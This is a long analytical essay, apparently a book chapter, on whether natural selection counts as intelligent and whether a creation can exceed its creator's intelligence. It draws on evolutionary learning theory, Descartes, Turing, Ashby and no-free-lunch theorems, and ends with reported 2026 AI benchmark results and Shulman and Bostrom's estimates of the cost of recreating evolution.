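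Valiant's populations learn to fit the conditions they meet. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) disputes the conventional view that such populations cannot prepare for conditions they have not yet met. Richard Watson, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, starts his argument from gene regulation, the way genes turn one another's activity up or down.

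Suppose an environment favours animals with both long legs and large lungs. A mutation that makes the long-leg gene also boost the large-lung gene brings both traits closer to what selection favours, so it spreads. Over many generations, traits that selection has favoured together come to develop together. Neural networks can store patterns by a similar rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active. Watson's group showed in 2014 that the two processes are mathematically equivalent. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) suggest that this kind of learning might explain how evolution produces "such apparently intelligent designs".

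### Networks that generalise

A memory of past environments is useful only if those environments return. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether evolved gene networks can also generalise to new ones. Their simulated organisms resemble insects with four features, such as antennae and wings, and each feature has two useful forms. The researchers treated eight combinations of these forms as one family of bodies but selected for only three of them, switching from one to the next at fixed intervals. Then they gave 5,000 simulated embryos random gene activity, let an evolved network develop them, and counted the adult forms.

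| Generations between switches | What the evolved network mostly produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise body that matched none of the three |
| 40,000 | All three bodies, and less often three others from the family |
| 2 million | The first two bodies |
| 4 million | The first body only |

Every run lasted 24 million generations. The three extra bodies in the second row had never been targets of selection, so the network had generalised to some extent, but no rate of switching produced the whole family. When Kouvaris and his colleagues followed the networks over time, they recognised over-fitting, a familiar fault in machine learning. At first the networks became better suited to both the three past environments and the rest of the family, but then they kept improving on the past three while getting worse on the others.

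Programmers have standard remedies for over-fitting, and the researchers tried three of them on evolution. Adding random noise to the target bodies helped a little but only postponed the over-fitting. A fitness penalty on strong connections between genes helped about as much, and the improvement lasted. A penalty on every connection, which left the organism with only a few, eliminated the over-fitting, and the networks produced all eight bodies. They also adapted faster when the researchers selected for each body in turn. If the penalty was too high, however, the networks learned nothing.

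No organism in this model spreads because it will be useful later. A mutation replaces the existing version only if it is fitter in the current environment, after a penalty for its connections. The networks with low penalties happened to be the ones whose structure reflected what the environments had in common. Blind selection can therefore prepare a population for something new, contrary to the claim that it never can, but the model shows this only for new environments that combine old parts. The networks would not have been prepared if survival had come to depend on a fifth feature.

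*Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016), from the same group, addressed the problem of fitness valleys. The group simulated 100 genes and 100 traits, with fitness depending on how neighbouring traits matched. Only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible bodies satisfied every match. When each gene controlled one trait, selection got stuck on a lower peak in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers then let connections between the genes evolve slowly through 1,600 episodes of 5,000 generations each, scrambling the genes' starting values before every episode. With the resulting network, selection reached one of the two best bodies from all 1,000 random starting points.

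The population still never becomes less fit on the way to a later gain. The evolved connections change how each mutation affects the body, so a genetic change that used to lead into a fitness valley now increases fitness. In a harder version, in which the required matches conflicted, later episodes also ended on higher peaks than earlier ones across 30 different landscapes. The set-up favours this result, though, because the networks evolved on the same landscape repeatedly. Few species can have faced one fixed set of demands 1,600 times while keeping their gene connections intact in between.

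Work outside the group supports part of the mechanism. In the simulations reported in *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, the best values of two traits rose and fell together in some populations and independently in others. Mutations came to affect both traits together only where the best values had moved together. Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016), in *Evolution and Learning*, responded to Watson and Szathmáry with another possible mechanism, in which genes that cells use together tend to fuse into one.

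Evidence from real organisms is thinner and harder to interpret. Over 40 million years, fruit fly species have diverged most in the aspects of wing shape that mutations change most readily. Past selection may have shaped the effects of mutations, as Watson's theory predicts, or wings may simply have evolved in the directions that mutation made easy.

### Where the learning stops

In 2022 the physicist Vitaly Vanchurin, the biologist Eugene Koonin and two colleagues described the whole of evolution, including the origin of life, as "multilevel learning". In their theory, genes change slowly, like the weights of a neural network, and bodies change quickly, like its activity. Learning at every level lowers a loss function, the measure of error that programmers reduce when they train a network.

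The theory requires a quantity that evolution keeps improving, and in some cases it is hard to say what that would be. Mean fitness falls in the prisoner's dilemma, and no measure of the population's mix can keep improving among side-blotched lizards. A theorist can choose a different quantity for each case, but then calling the process learning adds little. We don't say that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is learning about the bowl, even though it also lowers a quantity, its height.

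In 2024, Watson, the Tufts University biologist Michael Levin and their colleagues described networks of springs that stretch slightly under strain. A network that is disturbed repeatedly settles into better and better arrangements, without any reproduction or selection. They present this as a second source of adaptation in nature, and it may be one. But if springs can learn, learning in this sense is not enough to make something intelligent.

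Levin's own experiments suggest that bodies deserve some of the credit. His laboratory produced tadpoles with their eyes, jaws and nostrils in abnormal positions, and many still grew into frogs with largely normal faces because the organs kept moving until they were roughly in place. A mutation that shifts an eye may therefore do much less damage than a similar error in a blueprint. Levin thinks selection works on material that already solves problems. That would make evolution more effective than we would expect from a simple model of random changes, but the experiments are better evidence of intelligence in developing tadpoles than in selection.

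### When it helps to treat selection as an agent

People who call evolution intelligent may mean only that it is an as-if agent, something whose behaviour we can predict by treating it as pursuing a goal, whether or not it represents one. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* gives a useful test, which is whether assuming a goal saves us from working out each step. Assuming that Deep Blue wanted to win let its opponents predict that it would, even though they couldn't predict its moves. To predict the result of a billiard shot, we have to trace the paths of the balls.

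A commenter objected that, with enough freedom in choosing the goal, any behaviour fits some goal. Yudkowsky replied that one must be able to use the assumed goal to predict behaviour in advance. He also excluded cycles in which A replaces B, B replaces C and C replaces A, as happens with the lizards.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating selection itself as one, as in talk of "Mother Nature". He defends treating organisms as agents, provided that their traits work together towards a single goal, but is much more doubtful about treating selection that way.

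Sex ratios show why the difference matters. A farmer who wants a herd to grow quickly keeps many cows and a few bulls, and a Mother Nature who wanted populations to grow would do the same. Suppose a population has 900 females and 100 males. Every calf has one mother and one father, so the average male has nine times as many offspring as the average female. A mother who bears sons will therefore have far more grandchildren than one who bears daughters, and genes for bearing sons will spread until the sexes are about equal. We predict this correctly if we imagine each mother as trying to maximise her grandchildren, but not if we imagine selection as looking after the herd. We could say afterwards that Mother Nature had wanted equal numbers, but we would have worked that out by thinking about the mothers' interests.

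Treating selection as the agent works better for traits that can be judged by a fixed standard. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar eye can ask what would make its image sharper, and will often guess the shape of the lens. But the biologist could get the same answer by imagining that the animal wants to see. Treating selection as the agent seems to add only a shorthand for saying that many separate lineages have arrived at similar solutions.

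### Which disagreements are about facts

One way to sort these disputes is to drop the word "intelligent" and see what disagreement remains. Watson and Yudkowsky both accept that selection has no foresight. In *Intelligent design without a creator?* (The Conversation, 2016), Watson argued that if small improvements turn out to be enough to produce an eye, people might conclude that evolution was very smart to have found building blocks that make the problem look easy, rather than that a dumb process was sufficient. Yudkowsky takes the same history to show how far a stupid process can get. If they agree on how the building blocks arose, no discovery about eyes could decide between them.

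They may still disagree on the factual question of how much past selection has improved the supply of useful mutations in real species. If the effect is large, useful variants would arise more often and would change several traits together in ways that work, though Yudkowsky's figures for how long a gene takes to spread would still hold. Biologists could test this by evolving some populations of bacteria on a rotating set of related sugars and others on a single sugar, then giving all of them a new sugar from the same family and comparing how fast they adapt. They would also need to rule out the simpler explanation that the first group already had an enzyme that worked on the new sugar. How common inescapable valleys are in nature and how closely new environments resemble old ones are also factual questions.

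Kurzweil differs from Legg and Hutter on whether slowness makes a process less intelligent, but no experiment could settle this because it is a matter of definition. Whether intelligence requires foresight is also a matter of definition, but some definitions are better than others. Only a process with foresight can build scaffolding that is useless until the arch is finished, so a definition that ignores foresight will be a poor guide to what a process can do. Kurzweil adopts such a definition when he assumes that any process that produces complex designs is intelligent to some degree. This definition gives no evidence about what other designers, or the things they make, will be able to do.

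## Whether a creation can be more intelligent than its creator

Kurzweil's argument depends on the claim that a creator can make something more intelligent than itself. This conflicts with an older principle that a cause can't give its effect anything the cause lacks, so a mind must come from something at least equal to it. If that is true, people can't be more intelligent than whatever ultimately produced them, however slowly it worked, and no machine will be more intelligent than its designers.

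### Descartes and the flies

René Descartes gave the principle its best-known statement in the third of his *Meditations* (1641), as a step in a proof that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Theory of Ideas* quotes his argument that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, because the effect can get its reality only from its cause. Reality in this sense has three levels, and God, an infinite substance, has the most. Finite substances, such as minds and stones, have less because they depend on God, and modes, such as the shape of a stone, have the least because they depend on finite substances. Descartes found in himself an idea of an infinite being, judged that his finite mind couldn't have supplied it, and concluded that it came from God.

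Taken strictly, the principle has almost no bearing on machines, because an engineer and a computer are both finite substances, and thinking faster or better doesn't raise either to a higher level of reality. The principle could rule out a machine cleverer than its maker only on a finer scale, where more intelligence counts as more reality. Descartes encourages this reading when he says that only something at least as perfect as heat can heat a cold object. But people have always made fire by rubbing cold sticks together. A defender can answer that the heat was somehow present in the moving arms, since Descartes allowed a cause to contain its effect in some higher form. If the principle is read that loosely, it is hard to think of an effect it forbids.

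Descartes's contemporaries saw the problem and raised it in the Second Objections, which were mostly the work of the French friar Marin Mersenne and were published with the *Meditations*. In the Early Modern Texts version, the objectors say that flies and plants come from sun, rain and earth, which have no life, although life is nobler than anything lifeless. They were wrong about flies, which hatch from eggs, but most scientists now think that the first living things did come from lifeless chemicals. Descartes replied that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, and that if they did, sun, rain and earth would not be their total cause.

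This reply protects the principle by adding an unknown cause whenever the known ones look too small. It also makes the principle useless against Kurzweil, because a designer is never the total cause of a machine either. The total cause includes the materials, the power supply and everything that affects the machine after it is built.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

Ada Lovelace raised a related doubt in her 1840s notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Turing (1950) quotes her remark that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to do.

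Turing agreed that Lovelace had no reason to think the machines she knew could originate anything. But Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too, even if Babbage and Lovelace didn't realise it. Turing also asked who could be sure that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by a teacher.

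Turing then addressed the objection that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had carelessly calculated what they would do. He blamed the objection on the mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody knows whether White can always force a win. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that returned another number for any sixteen-figure number it was given. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

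Turing is right that programmers don't foresee everything their programs will do, but unpredictability alone doesn't show intelligence, since dice are unpredictable too. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and offered a comparison with an atomic pile. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put into them produces less than one idea in reply, but that in a few minds it sets off a whole theory. He asked whether someone could make a supercritical machine.

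Turing proposed writing a simple "child machine" and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he guessed that imitating an adult in conversation might take a billion, or about fifty years' work for sixty people who made no mistakes. If the child machine learned badly, the experimenter would change it and try again. Turing compared this process with evolution, matching the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

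A child machine does obey orders, as Lovelace said, but its order is to learn, and the person who gives that order may not know what the machine will end up knowing. Turing noted that if the teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the information the pupil receives is roughly limited to the number of rewards and punishments, or at most about one bit for each one in the measure used earlier for natural selection.

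### Ashby's chess-player

Turing had already discussed machines of this type with W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who later helped found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. *The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018) quotes a 1946 letter in which Turing told Ashby that a digital computer could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them, in the way Ashby had described. Ashby was the stricter Darwinian of the two and, according to Greif, believed that random variation and selection were the only way any system could adapt to its surroundings.

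In 1952 Ashby published the article "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" He asked whether a machine can contain more design than its designer put into it, and answered that it can if it is able to use information from its own experience.

A simplified version of the machine shows how a creation can be more intelligent than its creator. Suppose a poor chess player builds a machine whose 1,000 dials, each with 100 positions, determine how it plays. She doesn't know which settings are good, so she has the machine play many games, changing some dials at random when it loses and leaving them alone when it wins. She has supplied the rules of chess, the dials and a test for winning, but the settings that survive may win games for reasons that never occurred to her and that she might not follow even if someone explained them.

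The extra design comes from the games. If we ignore draws, each result carries at most one bit, so 10,000 games can give the machine up to 10,000 bits of information about good chess that its builder never had. This is Turing's limit again, but a machine that needs neither sleep nor a human opponent can play a great many games. Ashby concluded that the machine's true designer is its builder together with the environment that sends it information. Descartes could have accepted that, because the total cause is still as great as the effect, though the human builder is only a small part of that cause.

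Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, extended the idea from chess to any problem beyond human ability. He first argued that correct answers are extremely easy to produce. A doodling child might write down a true equation of trigonometry. An equation of thirteen symbols, each chosen from fifty, can be coded as 73 binary digits, and Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, by bouncing left and right, spell out that equation more than 100,000 times a second. But the child writes false equations just as readily, and the air also spells them out. As the child learns mathematics, it writes fewer equations and selects better ones, and Ashby took intelligence to be this power of selection.

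Ashby then asked whether a machine could amplify selection as an engine amplifies strength. A stoker drives a whole factory by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases the coal's much larger energy, though a medieval engineer would have said that no machine can deliver more work than a man puts into it. Ashby's example for selection is someone who hesitates between two plumbers and settles on Green, which is a choice of one bit. The secretary who then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a selection of 15.6 bits. With enough amplification, Ashby wrote, a brain-worker could bring an IQ of a million to a problem, though that figure would be meaningless on any real IQ scale.

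The secretary who looks up a plumber's number is a weak example, because she needs no more intelligence than her employer. Somebody else had already collected the numbers and printed them in order. Amplified selection is impressive only when nobody has already written the answer down. Ashby built a machine that met this condition, the Homeostat, from four boxes that disturbed one another electrically. Whenever its four needles moved away from the centre, it drew new internal settings from about 300,000 random combinations, and it stopped when the needles were steady again. Ashby didn't know in advance which combination would work. The Homeostat demonstrated the principle clearly, although keeping the needles centred was all it achieved.

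The obvious objection is that the search would take too long. The 1,000 dials have 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and no computer could ever try them all one by one. If each dial could be set correctly on its own, however, 100,000 trials would be enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Most real problems fall between these extremes. Ashby expected chess to be one of the harder ones, because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position. He thought it was a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

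In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a draughts program that scored positions by a weighted list of features and adjusted the weights as it played. He reported that after eight or ten hours of play it could play better than he could. Samuel didn't think this refuted Lovelace. A year later, in a reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he insisted that with machines "nothing comes out which has not been put in". If that means put in by the programmer, his own program is a counterexample, because he could not have put in more skill at draughts than he had.

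### No free lunch

William Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher who became a leading advocate of intelligent design, tried to turn remarks like Samuel's into a theorem. He started from a result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 under the name "no free lunch". In their notation,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here *f* is a landscape, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are any two search methods, *m* is the number of different candidates each has tried, and *d* is the list of heights a method has found. The sum runs over every possible landscape. The equation means that no method finds good candidates faster than any other, on average, across all landscapes.

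The earlier landscape of eight genotypes shows why. If we assign its eight fitness values to the genotypes at random, someone who tests the genotypes in alphabetical order will need 4.5 tests on average to find the best one. A hill-climber that never repeats a test and restarts when it gets stuck will also average 4.5, as will a searcher that always heads for the neighbours of the worst genotype so far. Random assignment makes a genotype's fitness unrelated to that of its neighbours, so there is no pattern for a clever method to exploit.

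In *No Free Lunch* (2002), and later with the engineer Robert Marks, Dembski argued that a search can succeed only if it already contains information about its target. Let *p* be the chance of success by blind luck and *q* the chance with the search in question. Dembski and Marks call the difference active information:

$$I_+ = \log_2\frac{q}{p}$$

Suppose that one of 1,024 boxes holds a prize. A blind guess succeeds once in 1,024 tries, and a map that raises the chance to one in two supplies 9 bits of active information. In a collection whose maps are, on average, no better than guessing, at most one map in 512 can be that good, because otherwise the average would be too high. Picking a good map from the collection at random therefore takes at least 9 bits of luck, as many as the map supplies. Dembski calls this the conservation of information. By the same measure, Dawkins's program for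 producing a line from *Hamlet* uses about 133 bits of active information, all of which, according to Dembski, Dawkins supplied when he typed in the target.

The mathematics is sound and fairly describes the *Hamlet* program, but the argument has a serious flaw when applied to nature. The theorem averages over every possible landscape, and in nearly all of them changing one letter of a genome alters fitness as much as replacing the entire genome. Real organisms don't live on such landscapes. Most single mutations do little, and a wolf with slightly longer legs runs much like its parents. Ashby made this point four decades before the theorem, writing that evolution would have been far slower if continuity were not so common in the world. Wolpert, reviewing Dembski's book, complained that its treatment of his theorems was "written in jello".

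In 2005 Wolpert and Macready also proved that the theorem fails for some kinds of self-play, in which candidates compete with one another to produce a champion. In these cases, some methods are better than others on average. Ashby's chess-player comes close to this if it plays against earlier versions of itself.

Dembski can answer that smooth landscapes are rare among all possible ones, so the smoothness is itself information that needs a source. He is right that selection's success depends largely on the structure of the landscape. But nobody has shown that the laws of nature were drawn at random from all the mathematical possibilities, and without that assumption we can't say how improbable a smooth landscape is. His answer also supports Kurzweil's main point, because if selection can draw on information in the laws of physics, then so can a machine, and its designer needn't have had that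 information first.

### Denton's objection

The biochemist Michael Denton objected on other grounds in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a 2002 collection in which Kurzweil debated his critics. Denton thought that organisms and machines are built in fundamentally different ways. An engineer makes a machine from separate parts that exist beforehand and keep their properties when someone takes the machine apart. The parts of an organism shape one another. In a protein, for example, the position of each piece depends on how the whole chain folds. Organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce. If minds depend on this sort of wholeness, engineers will never produce one by assembling separate parts.

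Kurzweil replied that Denton had described the machines of the day accurately but had given no reason why engineers couldn't adopt biology's methods. Engineers had already begun to do so with neural networks and evolutionary algorithms. Kurzweil's argument seems the better one. Nobody designs the individual weights of a trained neural network, and a weight means very little outside its network. Such networks still can't heal or reproduce, yet they beat the best human players at Go, so that kind of skill doesn't require those abilities. Denton might still be right that consciousness needs a living body, but Kurzweil's argument is about intelligence.

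However, to the extent that engineers succeed by copying designs that evolution produced, evolution is partly responsible for the machines, and people have outdone it by less than Kurzweil claims.

### Two ways to read the precedent

Kurzweil's general claim survives these objections, since none of them shows that a creation must be less intelligent than its creator. But evolution is weaker evidence for the claim than he suggests. If he is right that evolution's intelligence is almost zero, exceeding it is arguably no achievement. On his scale, a crow that works out in a minute how to reach a piece of food is also vastly more intelligent than the process that made it, and so is a frog that catches a fly. Exceeding a creator with so little intelligence doesn't show that anything can exceed a creator with a human mind.

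One could also conclude the opposite. If even a nearly mindless process produced human intelligence, then a creator can be much less intelligent than its creation, and people should be able to produce intelligence more easily than evolution did.

A little notation shows how far this second, more hopeful reading goes. Let *f*(*c*) be the highest intelligence that a creator of intelligence *c* can produce. Let *e* be evolution's intelligence and *h* that of people. Evolution produced people, so *f*(*e*) is at least *h*. If more intelligent creators never do worse than less intelligent ones, then

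$$f(h) \ge f(e) \ge h$$

People can therefore produce something at least as intelligent as themselves, as they already do by having children. To conclude that they can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, one has to assume that a more intelligent creator always produces a more intelligent creation, which is close to what Kurzweil set out to show.

The time evolution took weakens the inference further. Evolution had about four billion years, so the evidence shows only that *f*(*e*, four billion years) is at least *h*. The inequality therefore covers people who also have four billion years, and doesn't establish what they can do by 2029 or 2045. Kurzweil's measure discounts evolution's achievement because it took so long, but the long time is a large part of why evolution succeeded. The hopeful reading is still the more reasonable of the two, since it matters that no planner was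 needed, but it supports only a possibility and gives no date for it.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, accepts that evolution made something greater than itself, which he calls "up-creation". In The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, he doubts that people can do the same. A frog's mind clearly can't invent a mind better than a frog's, and a chimpanzee's probably can't either. Kelly infers that a mind must pass some threshold before it can up-create, and says we assume without proof that ours has passed it. We can vaguely imagine a greater mind, but that doesn't mean we can build one.

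Kelly's own example counts against the idea that a creator must reach some threshold of intelligence. He describes natural selection as a very dumb process, far less intelligent than any frog, yet it produced minds more intelligent than itself, which a frog cannot do. It had an enormous number of trials and a way of keeping the results. A frog has no means of varying and testing designs for minds, whereas people can set up such a search and, as Ashby's chess-player shows, needn't understand what it finds. There may still be a threshold, but it would be the ability to run a good enough search in the time available, and people might fall short of it even though they are brighter than frogs.

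Evolution is also a single case. It has produced crows, octopuses and apes as well as people, but these aren't independent trials, because they share ancestors and came from the same process. People build machines from different materials, by different methods and on a different timescale. If any of those differences affects whether a creation can be more intelligent than its creator, more examples from biology won't help answer the question.

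The word "intelligence" also changes meaning in the argument, and the result of the comparison depends on which meaning is used. When applied to evolution, it refers to a rate. When Kurzweil says that machines will be more intelligent than people, he means that they will be able to do things people can't, not just that they will give the same answers sooner.

| What "intelligence" measures | People compared with evolution | Machines compared with people |
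|---|---|---|
| Speed at tasks that both can do | People far ahead | Ahead in arithmetic for many decades |
| What each can do at all, given enough time | Evolution ahead on cells and brains, people on spacecraft | Varies from task to task |

On the first row the precedent holds, but it supports expecting only faster machines. On the second it isn't clear that people have outdone evolution, so there may be no precedent. Even the spacecraft are doubtful evidence that they have, because someone could credit evolution with whatever its products go on to make. Kurzweil credits it with the human brain but not with what human brains have done since. He has to draw the line somewhere, because otherwise no creation could ever outdo its creator, but he doesn't say why he draws it there.

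### What machines had done by October 2026

Kelly called the evidence for up-creation by people "negative and bleak". The one promising case he saw was Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, which he discounted because Kasparov had been unnerved by a move that he took for a human player's. That was a poor reason even then, since the machine had found the move regardless of what Kasparov believed about it. The objection no longer matters, because chess programs have been too strong for the best human players for about twenty years, and few of their programmers could have beaten a grandmaster.

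FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is a harder test. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the problems. QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems.

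The people who wrote these problems knew the answers, so a full score shows that the machine outdoes any one mathematician across the whole range, but not that it knows more than all of them together. New theorems would be better evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, but the company warned that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had only a day or so to examine them.

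On other tasks, the model's result depends on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard software the foundation uses to compare systems, and 99.9 per cent on software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the game. In March the best score by any system had been about half a per cent. The model is hard to place on a single scale of intelligence, because it solves research mathematics but still trails people at puzzle games when tested on the standard software.

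These results show, without any appeal to evolution, that people can make machines that do demanding intellectual work better than their makers can, so the general principle that an effect can't exceed its cause doesn't rule this out. The results don't show whether a machine can exceed people at everything, and the history of life can't show that either.

Kurzweil's forecast also depends on machines building better machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month, and the model's system card, a technical and safety report, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

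The two findings are compatible. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, machines would have to do half the work instantly. This estimate is crude, because a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the time, and people who no longer do one task can speed up another. But a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is steep, and if it continues, the lack of a doubling in September 2026 will soon be outdated evidence.

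## What evolution shows about the difficulty of building intelligent machines

Other writers have turned the more hopeful reading of Kurzweil's precedent into a stronger argument. If a process that can't plan produced human minds, they argue, then engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce minds too. This argument works without assigning evolution an IQ, but it fails if evolution's success was a fluke. That possibility is hard to rule out, because we would find ourselves on a planet where evolution succeeded even if such success were rare.

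### Two versions of the argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the argument in 1976. He wrote that the existence of several intelligent animals "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", a passage quoted in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). Across his early and later writings, his reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection produced intelligence, and did so more than once.
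2. Human engineers are already far better than natural selection at some kinds of design, and are catching up in the others.
3. So engineers will produce intelligence too, and before long.

Moravec compared this to flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects proved that something heavier than air could fly. The comparison supports the claim that intelligent machines are possible, but it is much less useful for predicting when they will be built. Someone in 1500 could have cited the same birds to predict that aeroplanes would come soon, and would have been four centuries too early. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) points out that some people made the opposite mistake, saying two years before the first powered flight that it was fifty years away. The "before long" in Moravec's conclusion therefore depends on his second premise, about engineers.

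The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more carefully, in three lines, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010).

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Kurzweil expected it by 2029.

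A critic can accept the first premise and reject the second, on the grounds that evolution needed a history too complicated to copy, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but the first now includes the claim that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, which we can't establish from biology textbooks.

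Even if both premises are true, they only support machine intelligence up to the human level. To argue for machines beyond that level, Chalmers adds that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but Chalmers points out that it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, but evolution's record does little to support that claim, which is about engineering.

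### Possible in principle, or feasible soon

A single human brain is enough to show that the laws of physics allow human-level intelligence, even if evolution had failed to produce it on every other planet. How soon engineers can build an equivalent depends on how long they have to search for a design that works, which we can't infer from the brain's existence.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore add a premise that Moravec and Chalmers left mostly implicit, that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. In the non-hard case, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life evolve intelligence like ours. In the hard case, workable designs are extremely rare and no smooth path leads to them. As an illustration, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that such intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

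Two arguments about machine intelligence start from the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The first is that a problem a blind process could solve can't be extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument requires some confidence in engineers, which has to come from outside biology, and that anyone with enough of that confidence no longer needs the argument from evolution. The second relies less on engineers' ingenuity, because they could run evolution again on a computer if they had a big enough one.

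### The cost of running evolution again

The size of that computer can be estimated in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Shulman and Bostrom leave out the first few billion years of life, because engineers can power a machine with electricity and don't need to recreate the chemistry of the cell. They start with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, and count neurons.

Insects dominate the count. There are about 10¹⁹ of them alive at a time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they have 10²⁴ neurons between them. Adding a factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵. (Before farming, all the human brains in the world contained fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, less than a ten-millionth of the total.) To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. If *c* is the number of FLOP per second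 needed to imitate one neuron, then

$$\text{speed required} = 10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = 10^{34}\,c \;\;\text{FLOP per second}$$

Estimates of *c* range from about 1 FLOP per second per neuron, for a model that lumps many neurons together, to about 10¹⁰ for a very detailed model. The speed required is then between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom print the lower figure as 10³¹, but the factors they list give 10³⁴.

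The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, it would take about 120 years to reach the low estimate and nearly 190 to reach the high one.

An engineer could avoid much of this computation. Much of natural selection was for traits like resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether a better-aimed search would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A reduction of 25 orders brings even the high estimate down to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which the largest AI data centres already exceed, but a reduction of 5 leaves even the low estimate at 10²⁹, far beyond any of them.

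### One planet in a million

All of this assumes that one run of evolution would be enough to produce intelligence. Suppose instead that a billion planets have life and that intelligence evolves on one in a million of them. Intelligent observers then exist on a thousand planets, and all of them find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet. If they conclude from this that intelligence is easy to evolve, they are wrong. Evolution failed to produce it on the other 999,999,000 planets, which therefore have no intelligent observers to notice the failure.

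This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only places where observers evolved contain anyone to look at the evidence. Any civilisation would find that intelligence evolved in its past, however hard it was to evolve. The conclusion we should draw from our past depends on how we reason about our own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules for doing so.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some class, such as all evolved civilisations. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Suppose there are a billion planets and, for simplicity, that all civilisations are the same size. You start out undecided between an "easy" theory, on which intelligence arises on every planet, and a "hard" one, on which it arises on one in a million.

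| Way of reasoning | If easy | If hard | Odds of easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Earth as a randomly chosen planet, and ask how likely it is to have intelligence | Certain | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| Self-sampling: ask what share of civilisations find that intelligence evolved at home | All | All | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication: ask how many such civilisations exist | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 |

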